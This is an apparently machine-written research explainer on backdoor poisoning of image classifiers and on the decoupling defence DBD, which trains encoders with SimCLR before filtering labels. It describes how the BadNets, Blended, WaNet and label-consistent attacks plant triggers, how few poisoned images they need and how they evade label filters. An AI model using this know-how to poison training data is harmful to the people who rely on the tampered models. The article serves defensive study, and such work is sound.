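# Training clean image encoders on poisoned datasets with self-supervised contrastive learning

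## Poisoned training sets and learning without labels

A backdoor in an image classifier is a hidden rule that an attacker has planted. The classifier sorts ordinary photographs correctly, but when a picture contains a particular pattern, called the trigger, it returns a class the attacker chose. An attacker can often plant a backdoor without access to the model by tampering with some of its training images, which researchers call data poisoning. Large image collections are expensive to gather and check, so people routinely train on pictures from sources they cannot vouch for.

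Many defences inspect the finished model or search the data for bad images before training. Others change how the model learns. The defender sets the labels aside and trains the encoder, the part of the network that turns an image into a list of numbers, on the contaminated images by self-supervised learning, which needs no human annotation. The labels are used only afterwards, and are treated as possibly wrong. Researchers disagree about how well this works. Some hold that without labels the network has little to associate a trigger with, while others hold that training without labels can itself link a trigger to a class. Both arguments depend on how attackers poison data and how a network learns from unlabelled images.

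### A poisoned dataset

Much of this research uses CIFAR-10, a small dataset with 50,000 training images of 32 by 32 pixels, 5,000 for each of ten classes such as frog, ship and cat. Suppose an attacker takes 2,500 images from the nine classes other than cat, stamps a small square into the same corner of each, and changes their labels to "cat". Cat is then the target class, and the class an altered image really belongs to, such as frog, is its source class. The poisoning rate, the share of all training images that the attacker has altered, is 5%. The share is much higher within the target class, where a third of the 7,500 images now labeled "cat" are altered images from other classes.

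Training adjusts an ordinary network until its outputs match the labels, including the labels on those 2,500 pictures. In a photograph of a frog, only the square predicts the label "cat", and it does so every time, so the network learns to associate the square with that label. It also learns what cats look like from the 5,000 real ones, so an owner who checks the model on ordinary test images will see nothing wrong.

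Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) demonstrated the idea on American traffic signs in *BadNets*. Their network classified stop signs as speed-limit signs when a sticker was present. With a yellow square the size of a Post-it note as the trigger, it misclassified about 90% of the stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on clean signs was 89.3%, against 90.0% for an untampered network. The researchers then stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, and the network classified a photograph of it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

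Two numbers describe how an attack has gone. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test images that the model classifies correctly. The attack success rate is the share of triggered test images from other classes that the model assigns to the target class:

$$\text{ASR} = \Pr\left[\,C(G(x)) = y_t \;\middle|\; y \neq y_t\,\right]$$

Here $x$ is a test image and $y$ its true class, $G$ is the function that adds the trigger, $C$ is the trained classifier, and $y_t$ is the target class. Both the attacker and the defender want high clean accuracy, but the attacker wants a high attack success rate and the defender wants it near zero.

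Papers differ on whether they include the condition to the right of the bar. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, 2019) and *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2022) include it, but the formula in the survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) leaves it out. Without the condition, a model that correctly labels a real cat with a square on it as a cat is counted as fooled. On a dataset with ten equal classes, an accurate model with no backdoor would therefore score close to 10% without the condition and close to zero with it. A reported success rate of 9% can mean that a backdoor survived or that there is none, depending on which formula was used.

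A poisoning rate of 5% is also high. When Turner and colleagues reproduced the patch attack on CIFAR-10, 75 mislabelled images, or 0.15% of the training set, were enough to plant a backdoor.

### The four standard attacks

Stamping a trigger on images of frogs and labeling them as cats is label-changing poisoning, often called dirty-label poisoning. Its weakness is that anyone who looks at the images can see that the labels are wrong, and a crude filter can narrow down which images to check. Turner and colleagues trained a classifier on 1,024 clean images and used it to rank 50,000 training images, 100 of them poisoned, by how badly their labels fit. The 300 worst fits included about 20 of the poisoned images.

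Label-preserving poisoning, often called clean-label, avoids this. The attacker alters only images of the target class and keeps their correct labels. Simply stamping the square on cat images hardly works. In the same study, even stamping a quarter of the target class raised the attack success rate above 50% for only one of the ten possible target classes. The network can already recognise a cat without the square, so it gains little by learning the square.

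The label-consistent attack addresses this by making the images hard to recognise before adding the trigger. One method used a generative model to shift each picture part of the way towards another class. The other, which worked better, added an adversarial perturbation, a small change to the pixels computed to raise the error of a separately trained network. A person still sees a cat, but the trigger is now the easiest way for a network in training to predict the label. With the adversarial version, 75 poisoned images gave a success rate above 50% for half of the classes.

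The other three standard attacks change labels and differ in the trigger. BadNets stamps a patch, as in the example. Blended lays a faint second picture over the whole image. WaNet warps the image slightly. Huang and colleagues ran all four attacks on CIFAR-10 without a defence, using ResNet-18, an eighteen-layer network common in this field.

| Attack | Trigger | Labels | Poisoned images | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
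|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 2×2 patch | changed | 2,500 | 94.92% | 100% |
| Blended | overlaid cartoon at 10% strength | changed | 2,500 | 94.14% | 98.25% |
| WaNet | slight warp of the whole image | changed | 2,500 | 94.29% | 98.64% |
| Label-consistent | 2×2 patch on perturbed images of the target class | kept | 1,250 | 94.82% | 99.19% |

*Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) introduced the Blended attack against face recognition. The attack combines an original image $x$ with a second picture $k$ to produce the poisoned image $\alpha k + (1-\alpha)x$. One picture they used was a Hello Kitty cartoon. At a blend ratio $\alpha$ of 0.1, every pixel is 90% original and 10% cartoon. In their experiments, adding 115 poisoned images to a training set of roughly 600,000 could push the attack's success rate above 80%.

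*WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) warps the image instead of adding outside content to it. The attack gives each point on a 4-by-4 grid a small random displacement, then interpolates between the points to get a smooth displacement for every pixel. It draws this distortion once and applies it to every poisoned image. Human testers asked to pick out the tampered images made mistakes on 28% of the images, compared with at most 7.7% for four older attacks.

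In Nguyen and Tran's original WaNet attack, the attacker also controlled training and mixed in correctly labelled images with other, random warps. Without those images, the network tended to learn incidental pixel artefacts instead of the warp. When other researchers adapt WaNet into an attack that only poisons the data, its success rate varies considerably. The table shows 98.64% with 2,500 images, but *Training Set Cleansing of Backdoor Poisoning by Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (Wang, Karami and colleagues, 2022) reports only 67.6% on an undefended network with twice as many. A low success rate under a defence is less impressive if the attack was already weak, so it should be compared with the undefended figure from the same paper.

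### Encoder and classifier

An image network has two parts, an encoder and a classifier. The encoder, also called the feature extractor or backbone, turns an image's pixels into a list of numbers called features. ResNet-50, a deeper version of ResNet-18, produces 2,048 features per image. The classifier, usually one or a few layers, uses the features to compute a probability for each class.

In ordinary supervised training, the encoder and classifier learn together from the labels, so the false "cat" label on a stamped frog changes both. Self-supervised learning trains the encoder without labels. Contrastive learning does this by using the identity of each image as the training signal. It trains the encoder to give similar features to two randomly altered copies of one photograph and dissimilar features to copies of different photographs. The altered copies are called views, and the random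 alterations are called augmentations.

### One step of SimCLR

*A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020) introduced SimCLR, the version of contrastive learning that both Huang's and Wang's groups use in their defences.

Each training step draws $N$ images at random, without their labels, and makes two views of each, giving $2N$ views. To make a view, the program crops a random region and enlarges it to full size, sometimes flips it, distorts its colours and blurs it, with new random settings each time. The encoder $f$ maps each view $\tilde{x}$ to features $h = f(\tilde{x})$. A small extra network $g$, the projection head, then maps $h$ to a shorter vector $z = g(h)$, which has 128 entries by default.

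The program next compares every pair of views by cosine similarity,

$$\text{sim}(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\,\lVert v \rVert},$$

the dot product of two lists divided by the product of their lengths. It equals 1 when the lists point in the same direction, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposed. For two views $i$ and $j$ of the same image, the loss (the quantity that training tries to make small) is

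$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log \frac{\exp\left(\text{sim}(z_i, z_j)/\tau\right)}{\sum_{k=1}^{2N} \mathbb{1}_{[k \neq i]}\, \exp\left(\text{sim}(z_i, z_k)/\tau\right)}$$

This loss is called NT-Xent, short for normalised temperature-scaled cross-entropy. The index $k$ runs over all $2N$ views in the batch, and $\mathbb{1}_{[k \neq i]}$ is 1 when $k$ differs from $i$ and 0 otherwise, so no view is compared with itself. The temperature $\tau$ is a positive number that controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss, and the logarithm is natural. View $j$ is the positive for view $i$, and the remaining $2(N-1)$ views are its negatives. The fraction can be read as the probability of picking view $i$'s partner from all the other views in the batch. The program averages the loss over every positive pair, in both orders, and adjusts $f$ and $g$ to lower it.

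For example, a batch containing a frog and a ship gives four views. Suppose the first frog view has similarity 0.9 with the second frog view and similarities 0.1 and 0.0 with the two ship views, and the temperature is 0.5. Dividing by the temperature gives 1.8, 0.2 and 0, whose exponentials are 6.05, 1.22 and 1.00, for a total of 8.27. The fraction is 6.05/8.27, or 0.73, and the loss is −log 0.73, about 0.31. If all three similarities were equal, the loss would be log 3, about 1.10. If the first ship view scored 0.8 instead of 0.1, the loss would be about 0.69, and training would push that view away harder than the other ship view. With the original similarities and a temperature of 0.1, the loss drops below 0.001, leaving almost nothing to learn from this batch.

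Real batches are far larger. At the default size of 4,096 images each view has 8,190 negatives.

The formula does not use class labels, so images of two different frogs in one batch are negatives for each other, just as images of a frog and a ship are. Two stamped images are also negatives for each other, even though both contain the square. But both views of a single stamped frog may contain the square, if neither crop cuts it off, and then the square is one of the things they share.

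The augmentations determine what the views have in common. The SimCLR researchers observed that with random cropping alone, the distribution of colours in a crop is enough to identify the photograph it came from. They suspected that networks exploit this shortcut and so learn poor features. Distorting the colours removes the shortcut, and the researchers found that combining it with cropping was crucial. Stronger colour distortion improved contrastive learning but did not help, or even harmed, supervised training.

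After training, the program discards the projection head $g$ and keeps the encoder $f$. The loss acts on the head's output $z$, but anyone who uses the encoder afterwards works with its output $h$. In a run where noise was one of the augmentations, Chen and colleagues trained small networks to detect whether an image contained added noise. The networks were right 99.5% of the time when given $h$ and 59.6% when given $z$, while guessing would be right 50% of the time. A defender against poisoned data therefore cannot assume that $h$ has lost everything the loss pushed the network to ignore.

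### MoCo and BYOL

SimCLR takes all its negatives from the current batch, so using many negatives requires a very large batch and a lot of hardware. An earlier method, MoCo, introduced in *Momentum Contrast for Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2019), avoids this by using a queue of features from recent batches as negatives. At every step, it adds the newest batch to the queue and drops the oldest. Stored features become outdated if the encoder that produced them changes quickly, so MoCo uses a second encoder for the queue and, after each step, moves its weights a thousandth of the way towards those of the first. The loss has the same form as NT-Xent, with one positive and all the features in the queue as negatives.

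*Bootstrap Your Own Latent* (Grill, Strub and colleagues, 2020) introduces BYOL, a method that does not use negatives. An online network receives one view of an image and learns to predict a target network's output for the other view. The loss is $2 - 2\cos$, where $\cos$ is the cosine similarity between the prediction and that output, so a similarity of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.2. This loss updates only the online network. The target network's weights are a slow moving average of the online network's weights.

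BYOL could get a perfect score by giving every image the same features, which would be useless. The researchers did not see this collapse in their experiments, and they hypothesize that the online network's extra prediction layer and the target network's slow updates together prevent it. Strictly speaking, BYOL is not contrastive, since nothing in it pushes the features of different images apart, including those of two stamped images in a poisoned dataset. BYOL was also less sensitive than SimCLR to the choice of augmentations, and lost much less accuracy when random crops were the only augmentation.

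### What the attacker and the defender control

Huang and colleagues state the assumptions behind these defences. The attacker can change the training data at will but cannot alter the network's design, the loss or any other part of the training. The defender runs the training and can choose any procedure, but has no clean labelled subset, a set of images whose labels are known to be untampered. This limits the defender's options, because most defences that work on a finished model need such a subset, and Wang and colleagues note that the performance of these defences tends to depend on how many clean images there are.

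This attacker is weaker than the one in the original BadNets and WaNet papers, who could also interfere with training. The attacker is stronger than the one in the face-recognition experiments with Blended, who only added pictures to a dataset without seeing it. The assumptions allow an attacker to design poisoned images specifically for a network that trains without labels.

In the CIFAR-10 example, discarding the labels removes 2,500 incorrect labels but leaves 2,500 pictures of frogs, ships and so on with a square in the corner. In label-preserving poisoning, the labels are already correct, so discarding them corrects nothing.

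Classifying images with a self-supervised encoder still requires labels, because the encoder outputs numbers rather than class names. The usual method is to freeze the encoder and train a single layer on its features with labels. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the largest SimCLR model reached 76.5% accuracy this way, which matched a ResNet-50 trained with labels from the start. Relatively few labels may be enough. When Chen and colleagues instead adjusted the whole network using 1% of the ImageNet labels, the correct class was among its top five predictions 85.8% of the time.

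A defender with a clean labelled subset of that size could train the classifier on it and ignore every other label. Without one, the defender has only the labels that came with the poisoned dataset. A random 1% of the CIFAR-10 example is 500 images, and on average 25 of them would be stamped pictures labelled "cat". Training the encoder without labels and then the classifier with them is known as decoupled training. Huang's group built the defence DBD on this method, and its later stages consist largely of working out which labels to trust.

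## The view that training without labels weakens the trigger

One reason to train without labels is that, in ordinary training, a false label forces the network to give the trigger more weight than the object in the picture. Wang and colleagues show why this happens with a classifier simple enough to work through by hand.

### What a false label demands

The classifier is linear, meaning that it scores each class by multiplying every pixel value by a weight and adding the results. It picks the class with the highest score. For any class, the score of a triggered image is therefore the original image's score plus the trigger's score, $f_c(x+\delta) = f_c(x) + f_c(\delta)$, where $f_c(x)$ is the score of image $x$ on class $c$ and $\delta$ is the pixel values that the trigger adds.

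Take a frog that the attacker has stamped and relabelled "cat". Suppose that after training the classifier favours the given label by a margin of at least $m$, and that it also favours "frog" by at least $m$ on the clean original:

$$f_{\text{cat}}(x+\delta) - f_{\text{frog}}(x+\delta) \ge m, \qquad f_{\text{frog}}(x) - f_{\text{cat}}(x) \ge m.$$

Adding the two inequalities cancels everything that depends on the frog and leaves

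$$f_{\text{cat}}(\delta) - f_{\text{frog}}(\delta) \ge 2m.$$

Suppose the margin is 3 and the clean frog image scores 8 for "frog" and 5 for "cat". If the attacker changes the label to "cat", the trigger must overcome the 3-point lead for "frog" and give "cat" a 3-point lead, so it must contribute at least 6 points. The four stamped pixels must therefore affect the difference between the scores at least twice as much as the whole frog does. If the attacker had left the label as "frog", the classifier could have met its margin even if the trigger contributed nothing.

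Wang and colleagues claim only that this "loosely suggests" a stronger tie between trigger and target class than between a frog's features and "frog". The model simplifies a good deal. A patch replaces pixels and a warp moves them, so neither adds the same $\delta$ to every image. The attacker replaced the clean original with the stamped copy in the training set, so the original's margin is an assumption about how the classifier handles unseen frogs. Deep networks are also not linear, so for those Wang and colleagues offer a heat map of the regions that most influenced a poisoned network's decision on one test image. The map centres on the trigger, but one image is weak evidence. The success rates near 100% on undefended networks are stronger evidence, since a network that assigns almost every stamped frog to "cat" must be giving the square more weight than the frog.

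If the attacker stamps only cats and keeps their labels, the trigger no longer has to raise the "cat" score, because the rest of the image already produces the margin. This fits Turner and colleagues' finding that plain stamping hardly works in that case. Their adversarial perturbations make the trigger necessary again. If a perturbed cat scores 2 points lower for "cat" than for "dog", the trigger has to add 5 points to reach a margin of 3.

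### Three ways to weaken a trigger

Removing the labels could weaken the trigger in three ways, which papers tend not to distinguish. Huang and colleagues, for example, combine two of them in one sentence of their introduction, saying that strong augmentations make the trigger "unlearnable" and that separate training disconnects it from the target label.

SimCLR doesn't use labels, so it would train the same encoder if someone corrected all 2,500 false ones. The false labels therefore can't teach the encoder that a square means "cat". But the encoder may still represent the square, and the classifier trained afterwards does use the false labels. The protection is also weaker when the attacker stamps only pictures of cats, because the encoder can then learn to associate the square with cats from the pictures alone.

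Augmentation can also damage the trigger, which helps the encoder match two views only if both keep it. Cropping can cut the square off, blurring can smear it and colour distortion can change it. Suppose, for illustration, that each view keeps a usable square 30% of the time. Both views then keep it in 9% of cases and neither does in 49%. In the other 42%, only one view has the square, and responding to it makes the two views harder to match. Damage can therefore make the trigger hinder matching instead of helping. As a precedent, SimCLR's designers used colour distortion to remove a colour shortcut. *Feature Dropout* (2022) treats this shortcut as a case of "feature suppression", where one feature crowds out the learning of others. This protection depends heavily on the trigger, though, because a cartoon blended over the whole picture, or a warp of the whole picture, leaves some trace in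 every crop.

Finally, a stamped frog still looks like a frog, and many of its crops leave out the square and show only part of an ordinary frog. If training groups ordinary frogs together, those crops should pull the stamped frog into the same group. Once the labels return, it would be an image labelled "cat" among images labelled "frog", much like an accidental labelling mistake. Wang and colleagues rely on this idea and present it as a hypothesis. It requires unlabelled training to put frogs near other frogs, which the loss does not obviously do, since it treats every other frog as a negative.

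### Why images of one class end up together

Wang and Isola (2020), in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*, split the contrastive loss into two goals. They scale every feature list to length 1, so that all features lie on a sphere, and define

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert f(x) - f(x^{+})\rVert^{a}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{uniform}} = \log\, \mathbb{E}\, e^{-b\lVert f(x) - f(y)\rVert^{2}}.$$

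Here $x$ and $x^{+}$ are two views of one image, $x$ and $y$ are independent draws from the data, $\mathbb{E}$ is an average, and $a$ and $b$ are positive constants. Alignment is good when two views of an image have nearly the same features, and uniformity is good when features spread evenly over the sphere. Wang and Isola proved that as the number of negatives grows without limit, the contrastive loss, minus a constant that depends only on that number, approaches the sum of two terms. The first is smallest exactly when the views of each image have identical features, and the second is smallest when features spread perfectly evenly, if that is possible.

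Neither alignment nor uniformity involves classes. In *An Augmentation Overlap Theory of Contrastive Learning*, Zhang, Wang and Wang (2025) use a counterexample to show that an encoder can achieve both perfectly without learning to separate classes. The encoder assigns each image its own random point on the sphere and maps all views of the image there. A classifier trained on these features does barely better than guessing, with about 10% accuracy on ten classes. Under such an encoder, a frog image stamped with the trigger would be no nearer to other frogs than to ships.

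What rescues the argument is overlap between views, an idea that *Chaos is a Ladder* (2022) introduced and Zhang's group developed further. Tight crops of two different cars may both show little more than a tyre. Training pulls the other views of each car towards its tyre view, and so pulls the two cars towards each other. Zhang's group draws a graph in which each image is a point and a link joins two images that can produce the same view. They assume that within each class one can get from any image to any other along such links. Under that assumption,

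$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} \le \mathcal{L}_{\text{contrast}} + 2D\varepsilon + 4\sqrt{\alpha} + \frac{e}{\sqrt{M}}.$$

The left side is the loss of a simple classifier that compares an image's features with the average for each class, and the first term on the right is the contrastive loss. Both are rescaled to make them comparable. $D$ is the largest radius of any class's graph, roughly the number of links from a central image to the most remote one. $\varepsilon$ is the largest distance between the features of two views of one image, $\alpha$ bounds the chance that two such views belong to different classes, $M$ is the number of negatives, and $e$ is about 2.72. The features of a class therefore stay close together when short chains link its images and the views of each image have similar features. With $D = 5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.02$, the differences between views add 0.2 to the bound.

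HaoChen, Wei and colleagues had proved a related result for a variant of the loss in *Provable Guarantees for Self-Supervised Deep Learning with Spectral Contrastive Loss* (2021). The points in their graph are all possible views, and the weight of a link between two views is the probability that one natural image yields both. Let $\alpha$ now be the error rate of a classifier that judges an image's class from a single view, and let $\rho$ measure how strongly connected each natural cluster is. If the encoder can represent the best solution and outputs more than twice as many numbers as there are clusters, a linear classifier on its features has an error of order $\alpha/\rho^{2}$, ignoring constants and logarithms. With $\alpha = 0.0001$ and $\rho = 0.1$, the ratio is 0.01.

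Neither theory is about poisoned data, so applying them here takes some care. The overlap is real for the square, since a crop that misses the corner is identical to one from the clean frog. For a blended cartoon, the overlap is exact only if the augmentations erase every trace of the cartoon. Stamped images are also linked to each other, because a tight crop of a stamped frog's corner may look much like a tight crop of a stamped ship's. The theorems do not settle which links have more influence on the encoder. HaoChen's group allows a class to consist of several separate clusters, which the classifier then joins under one label. If the stamped images formed their own cluster, a linear classifier could just as well learn to label it "cat".

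HaoChen and colleagues point out that two images in a real dataset almost never share an identical view, so a graph of the training images would have almost no edges. Their guarantee instead concerns the graph of everything the data source could produce, and relies on the network generalising from a sample. In a simplified model, Zhang and colleagues show that weak augmentations leave every image isolated, while overly strong ones make different classes overlap.

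### Small changes to pixels

Wang and colleagues expect an image with a trigger to get nearly the same features as the original because the trigger changes the pixels only slightly. Yet one of their triggers, a chessboard pattern that shifts alternate pixels by 3 brightness levels out of 255, succeeded 99.9% of the time against their undefended network. Evidently, a small change in pixels can produce a large change in a network's response if training rewards that response.

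Studies of adversarial perturbations disagree on whether encoders trained without labels react less to small changes. Gupta, Akhtar and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning Leads to Higher Adversarial Susceptibility*, found that these encoders react more than supervised networks do, for both images and video. They attribute this to the even spread of features over the sphere, which comes partly from pushing apart images of the same class. If they are right, this even spread, which is one of the two goals of the contrastive loss, weakens the defence.

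*High Fidelity Visualization of What Your Self-Supervised Representation Knows About* (2021) suggests the opposite. It uses a generative model to turn features back into pictures. After a small perturbation of a dog photograph, features from a supervised encoder produced a picture of a lion, while those from self-supervised encoders kept producing dogs until the perturbation was visible to a person. The paper shows this on example images and does not measure how often it happens. *Sample Efficient Detection and Classification of Adversarial Attacks via Self-Supervised Embeddings* (2021) reports a correlation of 0.854 between how visible an attack is and how far it moves images in SimCLR's feature space. The correlation is between averages for whole types of attack, and it does not show whether even the smaller moves are small compared with the distance between classes.

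The visualisation and the SimCLR measurements bear only indirectly on backdoors, because they involved perturbing images after the encoder had finished training. An encoder trained on a poisoned dataset repeatedly processes the same pattern on thousands of images, and whether it learns to respond to that pattern depends on whether doing so lowers the loss.

### When the trigger survives in both views

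Detecting the trigger square can lower the contrastive loss. With 5% poisoning, a batch of 512 images contains about 26 stamped ones, or 52 of the 1,024 views. Each stamped view has 1,023 candidates for its partner, the other view of the same image. If the square survives in every view, an encoder that detects only the square can rule out the 972 clean views, which leaves the partner and 50 views of other stamped images. At best, the loss for that view falls from log 1,023, about 6.93, to log 51, about 3.93.

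The square cannot help the encoder narrow the search further, because the remaining 50 views have it too. To find the partner among them, the encoder has to recognise the individual frog, and the loss pushes the stamped images apart from one another. Supervised training instead gathers them under one label. The encoder can also rule out most of the clean views using the frog alone, so it may not need the square for that either. *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* (2021) proves, for the setting it analyses, that the loss does not determine whether an encoder uses any given feature. One encoder can ignore the feature and another can distinguish its values, and both reach the lowest possible loss.

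In practice, networks often learn whichever features are easiest. Chen, Luo and Li (2020), in *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*, built datasets in which an easy feature competes with the one a user wants. In one, they placed two handwritten digits on a canvas, kept one 20 pixels wide and enlarged the other. When both were 20 pixels wide, a linear classifier on SimCLR's features identified the fixed-size digit correctly 98.7% of the time. When the other digit was 80 pixels wide, accuracy on the small one fell to 20.3%, close to the 16.5% of an untrained network, while the supervised network stayed at 99.0%. In another experiment, they attached a random number to each image in extra channels that the augmentations left unchanged. A few bits were enough to stop SimCLR from learning the digits in the images, and neither larger batches nor other contrastive losses solved the problem.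 BYOL was also affected in preliminary runs, although it uses no negatives.

These results count against any general claim that contrastive learning ignores superficial patterns. But a trigger is a milder case than the random numbers. At 5% poisoning, its presence or absence carries about 0.29 bits per image on average, and it does not help distinguish one stamped image from another. It is unlikely to stop the encoder from learning frogs, but a backdoor only needs the encoder to record the square alongside the frog. Chen, Luo and Li conclude that in practice augmentation is what removes such easy features. So of the three ways to weaken a trigger, damage from augmentation matters most, and it is also the one an attacker can most directly design against.

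### Where the poisoned images lie

Huang and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on versions of CIFAR-10 poisoned with either BadNets or the label-consistent attack, once with labels and once with SimCLR. They plotted the features with t-SNE, which reduces each image's long list of numbers to a point on a flat map, keeping near neighbours close where possible. Under both attacks, the triggered images formed a separate cluster after supervised training but lay near images of their true classes after SimCLR.

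The defence predicts this for BadNets. The label-consistent result is harder to interpret because those poisoned images really are cats, so lying near their true class also puts them in the target class. In an appendix, Huang's group instead describes the poisoned images in the same plot as separated into different areas, and suggests that the adversarial perturbations make them resemble other classes to a network. This is hard to reconcile with the first description. If the images do lie among ordinary cats, a defender would find no mismatch between their positions and their labels.

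The two runs also differed in more than their use of labels. The supervised run lasted 200 epochs (passes through the data) with light augmentation such as random crops and flips. The SimCLR run lasted 1,000 epochs and added colour distortion and blur. Readers therefore cannot tell from the plots whether the missing labels weakened the trigger or the augmentations damaged it. A supervised run with SimCLR's augmentations would have helped to separate the two effects. Huang's group also plotted all the poisoned images for the supervised run but only 30% of them for SimCLR, which makes a cluster harder to see in the SimCLR plots.

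t-SNE maps can misrepresent how well separated clusters are. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, proved that data with arbitrarily weak clusters can produce the same map as data with strong ones, because adding a constant to all the squared distances leaves the map unchanged. They also found that t-SNE often absorbs distant outliers into the main clusters. *T-SNE Is Not Optimized to Reveal Clusters in Data* (2021) gives examples of well-separated groups that t-SNE fails to separate on the map. So the gap around the triggered images in the supervised plots may look wider than it is, and the lack of a separate cluster under SimCLR does not show that the encoder has lost the trigger.

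Wang and colleagues have firmer evidence, because their cleansing method compares images directly in feature space. When CIFAR-10 contained 1,000 patch-stamped images, about 97% of them had a false label that differed from the most common label among their nearest neighbours. This supports the idea that stamped images do not cluster with the target class.

Comparing neighbours can still miss a small, consistent shift. Suppose two ordinary frogs typically lie 10 units apart, and the square moves a frog's features by 1 unit in a direction that nothing else affects. The stamped frog is then about 10.05 units from a typical frog, so its neighbours and its place on a map hardly change. But a linear classifier that puts a large weight on that direction could pick out every stamped image, and in the CIFAR-10 example all of them are labelled "cat".

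## The decoupled training defence and its results

Researchers can test whether a classifier would exploit such a shift by training it on the encoder's features with the false labels included. Huang and colleagues ran this test while developing DBD (decoupling-based backdoor defence), which they presented in 2022 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Their results are still the main evidence that training without labels weakens a trigger, but they are nearly five years old, and every attack in the main tables dates from 2021 or earlier. Later researchers treat DBD as a standard point of comparison, and the defence in *Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset* (2023) uses DBD's final training step.

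### Three stages

DBD first trains the encoder with SimCLR on every image in the dataset, including the poisoned ones, with all labels removed. This stage lasts 100 epochs, a tenth as many as Huang's group used for its t-SNE maps. The group chose the shorter run to save computing time, reasoning that at this stage an encoder free of the trigger mattered more than a highly accurate one.

In the second stage, DBD freezes the encoder and trains the layers on top of it for 10 epochs on all the images, using the dataset's labels. In the CIFAR-10 example, 2,500 stamped images are still labelled "cat". If a stamped frog lies among ordinary frogs in feature space, the classifier can hardly classify it as a cat without also misclassifying the frogs around it. It therefore keeps giving "cat" a low probability for that image, and the loss stays high. DBD then ranks all the images by loss, keeps the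 labels of the lower half and deletes the labels of the other half.

The third stage trains the whole network, including the encoder, on the 25,000 images that still have labels and the 25,000 that do not. After every epoch, DBD ranks the images again with the updated model, so an image can lose its label or get it back.

The filter does not have to separate poisoned images from clean ones accurately. It can delete thousands of correct labels because the third stage still learns from the images themselves, but it must leave few poisoned images with their labels. On CIFAR-10, Huang's group counted 8 such images for BadNets, 6 for Blended, 38 for WaNet and 13 for the label-consistent attack. Keeping a random half of the labels would have left about 1,250 for each of the attacks that change labels and 625 for the label-consistent one. Only the WaNet count looks high enough to be a concern. It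 is 0.15% of the labelled images, the same share that was enough for an attack with a plain patch in Turner's experiments, although a warp is harder to learn than a patch.

### Symmetric cross-entropy

The second stage uses a loss designed for datasets with wrong labels. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Symmetric Cross Entropy for Robust Learning with Noisy Labels*, start from ordinary cross-entropy, the usual loss for training a classifier, and add a copy with the prediction and the label exchanged:

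$$\ell = \alpha\left(-\sum_{k} q_k \log p_k\right) + \beta\left(-\sum_{k} p_k \log q_k\right)$$

Here $p_k$ is the probability that the classifier gives to class $k$, and $q_k$ is 1 for the class on the label and 0 for all others. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are positive, and DBD sets them to 0.1 and 1. The second sum contains the logarithm of zero, which is undefined, so the method replaces it with a negative constant $A$. Writing $p$ for the probability of the given label, the loss then simplifies to

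$$\ell = -\alpha \log p + \beta\,|A|\,(1-p).$$

The added term changes how much each image influences training. Under ordinary cross-entropy, an image raises the score of its given label in proportion to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the classifier assigns to that label, so images with the least probable labels have the most influence. Under the symmetric loss, the influence is proportional to $\alpha(1-p) + \beta|A|\,p(1-p)$, and the second term, which is the larger part, approaches zero as $p$ does.

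Suppose the classifier gives the label "cat" a probability of 0.01 for a stamped frog mislabelled as a cat, and 0.5 for a real but unusual cat. Ordinary cross-entropy gives these labels forces of 0.99 and 0.5, so the false label's force is about twice the true one's. With $A = -4$, which Wang and Ma's group used on CIFAR-10, the symmetric loss gives forces of 0.14 and 1.05, so the true label's force is more than seven times the false one's. The classifier therefore learns the difficult cats but mostly doesn't learn the stamped frog's false label, and the frog's loss stays high.

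Huang's group illustrate this with a chart of losses for BadNets at a 20% poisoning rate, where the gap between poisoned and clean images is much wider under the symmetric loss. Both losses fall steadily as $p$ rises, so for any one trained classifier they rank the images in the same order. The filter uses only that order, so the symmetric loss can improve it only by producing a different classifier. The chart may also exaggerate the difference between the two losses, because the group rescaled all losses to run from 0 to 1. Ordinary cross-entropy has no upper limit, so a few very large values could compress the rest of its chart and make the gap look narrower than it is.

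Wang, Ma and colleagues proved that the added term on its own tolerates wrong labels. If labels are wrong at random, the best classifier on the noisy data is also the best on clean data as long as the fraction of wrong labels is below $1 - 1/K$ for $K$ classes, which is 90% for ten classes. A similar result holds when some classes are mislabelled more than others, provided that a perfect classifier exists and each class has more correct labels than labels of any one wrong kind. The CIFAR-10 example would easily satisfy the second condition, since fewer than 6% of frogs are labelled "cat". But the proof assumes that every image within a class is equally likely to have a wrong label. In a poisoned dataset, the mislabelled frogs are exactly those with a square. The guarantee applies only if the encoder's features already leave out the square, so that the stamped frogs look like random labelling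 mistakes.

### MixMatch

In its third stage, DBD uses MixMatch, a method that Berthelot, Carlini and colleagues (2019) introduced for learning from a mixture of labelled and unlabelled images. The model guesses a label for each unlabelled image by classifying two randomly altered copies, averaging the two sets of probabilities and exaggerating the differences between the averaged probabilities. By default, it does this last step by squaring each probability and rescaling them to add up to 1. An average of 60% frog, 30% cat and 10% ship becomes 78%, 20% and 2%.

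MixMatch then blends random pairs of images, together with their labels, and trains on the blends. The loss is cross-entropy on the labelled part plus a weighted squared difference between the prediction and the guessed label on the unlabelled part. Berthelot and colleagues chose the squared difference because it is bounded, which limits the effect of a bad guess. Their weight for CIFAR-10 was 75, while Huang's group used 15.

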